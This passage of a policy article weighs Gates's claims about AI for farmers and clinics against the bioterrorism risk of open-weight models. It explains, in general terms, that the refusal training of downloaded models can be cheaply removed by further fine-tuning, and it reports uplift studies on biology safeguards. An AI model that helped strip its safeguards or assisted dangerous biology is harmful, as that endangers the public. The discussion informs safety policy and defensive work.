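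The best evidence on behaviour comes from a randomized trial that Fiona Burlig, Amir Jina and colleagues ran in 250 villages in Telangana, in southern India, in 2022. Farmers in some villages received a forecast of the monsoon's start about a month ahead, others were offered insurance against a late monsoon, and the rest got neither. The researchers first asked farmers when they expected the rain, because a forecast is good or bad news depending on whether it predicts an earlier or later start than the farmer expected.

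Farmers who got bad news cut the land they planted by about a fifth. Those who got good news spent more on seed, fertiliser and other inputs. Insurance also led farmers to invest more, but it didn't help them match their crops to the season. Harvests changed along with the planting, but the effects on profits and household spending were much less clear, so the trial gives strong evidence on behaviour but only weak evidence on income. The forecast came from a statistical method rather than one of the new AI models, so the trial supports the use of good early forecasts, which AI can make cheaper and more widely available.

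Because farmers respond so strongly to forecasts, errors can also do harm. A farmer who leaves a fifth of her land unplanted because of a wrong forecast loses part of a year's income, and a single text message can lead millions of farmers to make the same mistake.

#### FarmerChat and other advice by phone

FarmerChat, from the nonprofit Digital Green, answers farmers' questions by text or voice in their own languages. It searches a library of vetted farming advice and uses a language model to write a reply from the results, which should reduce invented answers. In a 2024 paper, its developers reported that it had reached more than 15,000 farmers in four countries and could answer about three quarters of the more than 300,000 questions it had received. The paper didn't measure whether farmers followed the advice or harvested more. Digital Green says AI can cut the cost of advising a farmer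 from about $35 to 35 cents, which would be a large saving if the advice worked equally well.

Digital Green also ran a project for about 7,000 chilli growers in Telangana, with Gates Foundation money. The World Economic Forum, a partner in the project, reported that yields rose by 21 percent and that farmers earned about $800 more per acre in a season. These results don't come from a randomized trial. The project combined a chatbot with soil tests, machine grading of the crop and help with selling. Farmers also got prices about 8 percent higher, which advice alone would not explain.

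In a 2019 article in Science, Raissa Fabregas, Michael Kremer and Frank Schilbach combined trials of older services that sent farming advice by phone, and found that the advice raised yields by about 4 percent. On a plot that produces a tonne of maize worth $250, that adds $10 a year. The gain easily justifies a service that costs a dollar, but it is much less than the substantial rise in output Gates expects.

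| Evidence | Reach | Behaviour | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's monsoon texts, 2025 | 38 million farmers | 31–52% of those surveyed in two states reported a change | Not measured |
| Telangana forecast trial, 2022 | 250 villages in the trial | Clear changes in land and spending, against a comparison group | Harvests changed; profits unclear |
| FarmerChat, 2024 paper | More than 15,000 farmers | Not measured | Not measured |
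| Telangana chilli project | About 7,000 farmers | Reported cuts in pesticide and fertiliser | About $800 an acre reported, with no randomized comparison |
| Earlier phone advice, combined trials | Varies by trial | More farmers used recommended inputs | Yields up about 4% |

### Is farming the fastest?

Gates is right if "fastest" refers to reach. India texted 38 million farmers in one season, while Horizon1000 was still describing a pilot in Rwanda nine months after its launch. He is probably also right if it refers to changes in behaviour, since the Telangana farmers changed their planting within weeks.

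Gates has not shown a benefit for income. He told NPR that hundreds of thousands of farmers were already becoming far more productive with AI tools, but trials so far have not established a gain of that size. Measured results are stronger in education, where three African trials found better scores. Those pupils won't earn more for years, though, while a farmer could benefit at the next harvest.

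Researchers could settle the matter fairly cheaply. The rule of thumb for clinic trials has a version for yields:

*n ≈ 16 × s² / d²*

Here *s* is how much yields vary from farm to farm and *d* is the gain researchers want to detect. If *s* is 60 percent of the average yield and *d* is 4 percent, each group needs about 3,600 farmers. Neighbours share the same rain, so a trial that assigned whole villages would need several times more, perhaps 20,000 in all. That is a tiny fraction of the farmers India texted, and the trial would take a single season. Researchers would also have to track prices, because if millions of farmers grow more of the same crop, its price may fall and pass some of the benefit to buyers.

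An AI slowdown would not restrict narrow tools such as weather models. GraphCast has about 37 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, while a frontier chatbot has many billions. Adding weather stations in Africa would probably improve GraphCast's forecasts more than building stronger chatbots would.

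## Open models as a route to access and a route to misuse

Few people worry about who downloads a single-purpose weather model like GraphCast, but Gates has described general chatbots that anyone can download as both a help and a danger. At the Doha Forum in December 2025, he said that wide access to AI was assured because there would be "lots of free open-source capability", TRT World reported. A month later, in the annual letter that Pringle reprinted, he wrote that non-state terrorists creating a biological weapon with the help of open-source AI was a greater risk than a natural pandemic.

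Most of the models he means are open-weight, which means anyone can download, run and modify their trained parameters. James Landay of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI calls this "open distribution" because the developers usually don't release their training data and methods.

The same disagreement came up at India's AI summit in February 2026. Prime Minister Narendra Modi asked for AI to be "democratised" for the Global South, while Sam Altman of OpenAI warned that open-source AI could help people make pathogens, according to Newswav.

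### What a clinic gains from a model it can keep

A clinic that uses a closed model, such as Claude, sends each question to the company's servers and pays for the answer. A clinic that downloads an open model pays the developer nothing, but it needs a computer, electricity and someone to maintain the equipment. Suppose the computer costs $3,000 and lasts three years, or $1,000 a year. If each nurse's long consultations would cost $360 a year on a paid service, the computer pays for itself with three nurses. If each nurse asks only short text questions, at about $3.60 a year, the clinic would need nearly 280 nurses to recover the cost of the computer. So for simple uses, the lack of a fee is a fairly small advantage.

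Other advantages probably matter more. The software keeps working when the internet fails, and patients' records can stay in the building. The supplier can't raise the price or retire the model, which removes much of the worry about Rwanda's dependence on Anthropic.

Local developers can also retrain an open model without asking permission. Jacaranda Health, a maternal-health nonprofit in Kenya, trained a version of Meta's Llama on Swahili to answer questions from pregnant women and new mothers. In Uganda, Sunbird AI built its Sunflower models on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and reported the best comprehension so far in most of the country's languages. Neither group could have afforded to train such a model from scratch.

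Nobody knows how many clinics and start-ups in Africa and South Asia run downloaded models, because a downloaded model doesn't report back to its developer. The available figures measure other things:

- Microsoft's researchers estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot with open weights, two to four times as much as people elsewhere. They put its share of the chatbot market at about 18 percent in Ethiopia and 17 percent in Zimbabwe.
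- India accounted for about 16 percent of downloads of DeepSeek's app in the weeks after its launch in January 2025, the largest share of any country, according to the analytics firm Appfigures.
- Worldwide, Chinese models made up about 17 percent of downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in the year to August 2025. American models made up just under 16 percent.

Most DeepSeek users probably rely on the free app, which runs on the company's own servers, so they don't get the privacy or offline use that running the model locally would allow. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) said that "cost and fine-tunability" drive the adoption of Chinese models. If only the United States restricted open releases, African developers would use more Chinese models.

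### Why nobody can take a release back

Closed models have several layers of protection. OpenAI, for example, trains its models to refuse dangerous requests, runs software that flags suspicious questions about biology, and can suspend a user's account or call in the police (Jackson, 2025, *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Bad Actors Create Bioweapons*).

Refusal training is the only safeguard that comes with a downloaded model, and a user can undo it. Refusals depend on parameter values that the developer set late in training. Someone who has the parameters can train the model a little more on examples that comply with every request, which largely removes the refusals and leaves its other abilities in place. In 2023 researchers did this to one of Meta's Llama models for less than $200.

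*Beyond the Binary* (2026) pointed out that open releases are also permanent. If Anthropic discovers that Claude gives dangerous answers, it can change the model for every user at once. Meta can publish a safer Llama, but anyone can keep using the old one. This lets a clinic keep a model that its supplier changes or withdraws, but it also lets a terrorist keep a dangerous one.

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 20 other companies argued in a 2026 open letter that openness makes AI safer (Microsoft, 2026). They say outside researchers can examine open models and find weaknesses, while closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. They also compare open models to open-source software, which became more secure because so many people could inspect it.

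That comparison works for software bugs, because a patch closes the hole for everyone who installs it, but much less well for biology, because a person who wants a dangerous answer won't install the patch. The companies' argument about concentration is stronger, since depending on a few suppliers of closed models is risky for a poor country. The companies also have money at stake, as Nvidia sells the chips that run open models.

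The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, warned that a single serious misuse could turn the public against open models. If that happened, Jacaranda and Sunbird might lose access to future models because of a misuse they had no part in.

### Does AI help beginners with dangerous biology?

Gates told Ezra Klein in September that AI's ability to help a bioterrorist kill hundreds of millions of people "exists today", according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *'A billion deaths'*. He added that small groups could now design something "worse than smallpox", a task that once took the resources of a nation state. In August he put the risk of bioterrorism at about 50 times that of a natural pandemic, Tech Brew reported. If he meant frequency, that is hard to believe, because pandemics as deadly as Covid have come once or twice a century, and 50 times that rate would mean at least one such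 attack every two years. He may have meant expected deaths, which can be high even when a very deadly attack is unlikely.

The public evidence supports part of his claim, because models clearly have the knowledge. Pannu (2025) told a US House committee that some now outperform expert virologists on a test of practical laboratory knowledge. In a study published in February 2026, researchers from Scale AI and SecureBio gave beginners biology problems to solve on a computer. Those with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and about 90 percent of the model users said the safeguards caused them little difficulty.

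Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues ran a randomized trial in the summer of 2025 in which 153 beginners spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks related to work with viruses. Only 5.2 percent of those with language models finished the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, but chance could explain all the differences. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

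This resembles the clinic trials, where AI improved the written plan much more than the patient's health. A beginner with excellent instructions still lacks manual skill and has no experience recognizing a failed experiment. But the trial is only partly reassuring, because newer models are much stronger than those of mid-2025. It also tested beginners, while Gates's smallpox remark concerned small groups that may include trained biologists, about whom there is far less public evidence.

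The Deep Dive's *The CEOs Behind ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Just Warned Congress* reports that in June 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies wrote to Congress that the evidence was "genuinely mixed" but that the trend justified acting now. Their summary is fairer than Gates's. However, Constantin reported that Gates dates the crossing of the biological threshold to early 2026. The best open models are only some months behind the frontier, so if Gates is right, open models with the same abilities are arriving about now.

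### Who would die in an engineered pandemic

The World Health Organization estimates that Covid caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. About 85 percent were in low- and middle-income countries, roughly their share of the world's population, even though their people are younger and Covid mostly killed the old. Their young populations would not protect them from a pathogen that killed children. Vaccines also reached low-income countries late. In January 2022, about one person in ten there had received a first dose, compared with about three quarters of people in high-income countries.

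Epidemics also kill health workers. Ebola killed about 8 percent of Liberia's doctors, nurses and midwives in 2014 and 2015. At its current pace of hiring, Rwanda would need nearly five years to replace a loss on that scale. Alyssa Parpia and colleagues estimated that in the three worst-hit countries, the disruption to care could have caused about 10,600 extra deaths from malaria, HIV and tuberculosis, nearly as many as Ebola itself caused.

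So open models would also endanger the people Gates hopes to help with them. For a rough comparison, suppose open models could save 1 percent of the 4.8 million children who die each year, or 48,000 lives, that closed models couldn't. The table shows how large an added yearly chance of an engineered pandemic would cancel that benefit.

| Deaths in the pandemic | Added yearly chance that cancels the benefit |
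|---|---|
| 1 million | 4.8% |
| 15 million (Covid in 2020 and 2021) | 0.32%, or 1 in about 310 |
| 1 billion (the figure Gates has used) | 0.005%, or 1 in about 21,000 |

For comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 biosecurity and biology experts in 2025 about the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median answer was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent once AI matched a top team of virologists on a difficult test. Most of them expected AI to take years to reach that level, but a model already had. If open models accounted for a quarter of the increase, they would add 0.3 percentage points to the yearly chance, which would almost exactly cancel their benefit if the typical epidemic were as bad as Covid. Most such epidemics would probably be much smaller. Whether the harm outweighs the benefit therefore depends heavily on the chance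 of the very worst pandemics, which nobody can estimate well.

### Weighing the remedies

| Remedy | Does it help against models already downloaded? | Cost to clinics | Gates's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluations before release | No | Low | Supports |
| Platforms that governments can check | Only if users comply | High for offline clinics | His own proposal |
| Filtering the training data | No | Probably low | Not one of his seven steps for Congress |
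| Subsidised access to closed models | No | Internet access, and dependence on a supplier | His foundation pays for it |
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | Yes | None | Wants stronger biosecurity in general |
| Disease surveillance | Yes | None | Supports |

**Safety evaluations.** Besides asking Congress to require evaluations, Gates called for outside audits at a Financial Times summit in November, according to United Daily News (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper. An evaluation of an open model has to assume that someone will remove its safeguards. OpenAI tested its open gpt-oss models this way before releasing them in August 2025. It trained a version to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and found that it still fell short of the company's closed model o3. Any developer can run the same test before a release, though the test can't account for every method later used to improve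 the model.

American rules wouldn't bind Chinese laboratories, which publish the strongest open models. Gates told Reuters reporter Dastin that China might agree to restrict dangerous releases if the United States went first. He also wants countries to monitor AI's ability to create molecules and carry out biological attacks, and says this monitoring would not hold back the industry. China gains influence from its open models, so it may need more persuading than he suggests.

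Gates proposes that open models stay free and customisable but run only on platforms where authorities can confirm that the safeguards are still in place, Constantin reported. Gates also wants records of how people use the models, since a kill switch alone would not prevent an attack, according to Osmonbekov.

Clinics without internet couldn't run their models on such a platform, though, and terrorists would avoid it. The rule would work best for the largest models, which need data-centre hardware that few companies rent out. Governments could exempt models small enough to run on a clinic's own computer, but they would need to review the exemption regularly because small models tend to match the abilities of large ones within about a year.

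Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that a model never learns it and safety doesn't depend on refusals that users could remove. In August 2025 researchers from EleutherAI, a nonprofit laboratory, and the UK AI Security Institute tested this on small models. The filtered models resisted extensive retraining on biological-threat material and lost almost none of their unrelated abilities. They could still use dangerous information that a user supplied, and nobody has shown that filtering works as well on frontier models. A nurse needs to know the symptoms and treatment of Ebola, not how to grow the virus, so a careful filter should remove little that she needs. That makes filtering the most promising way to keep open models available to clinics.

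Donors can subsidise access to closed models, as the Gates Foundation already does through its deals with OpenAI and Anthropic. The company keeps its safeguards and can see misuse, while the donor pays. At $360 a year each, long consultations for a million African health workers would cost $360 million a year, nearly three quarters of what the foundation plans to spend on AI. Short text questions would cost only $3.6 million. But subsidies don't stop anyone else from downloading an open model, so they improve safety only if governments also restrict the most dangerous releases.

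Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen each order for dangerous sequences, whichever AI model the customer used. The AI company heads asked Congress to make this compulsory, but American rules don't yet cover the whole private market, according to Harvard's Belfer Center. Screening costs clinics nothing and targets a physical step that a chatbot can't do for an attacker.

At the November summit, Gates proposed large-scale monitoring of air, wastewater and blood to catch outbreaks early. In his December letter, he asked for a global early-warning system that uses AI, according to ITHome (2026), a Chinese technology site. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense (2026), an American advisory group, also recommends surveillance that uses AI.

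Disease surveillance is the one remedy that would help poor countries even if no terrorist ever attempted an attack, because the same laboratories would detect Ebola and cholera. But it can't prevent an attack, and an early warning saves few lives if vaccines take a year to reach Africa. The aid cuts also fall heavily on some of the places where an early warning would help most, including the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda.
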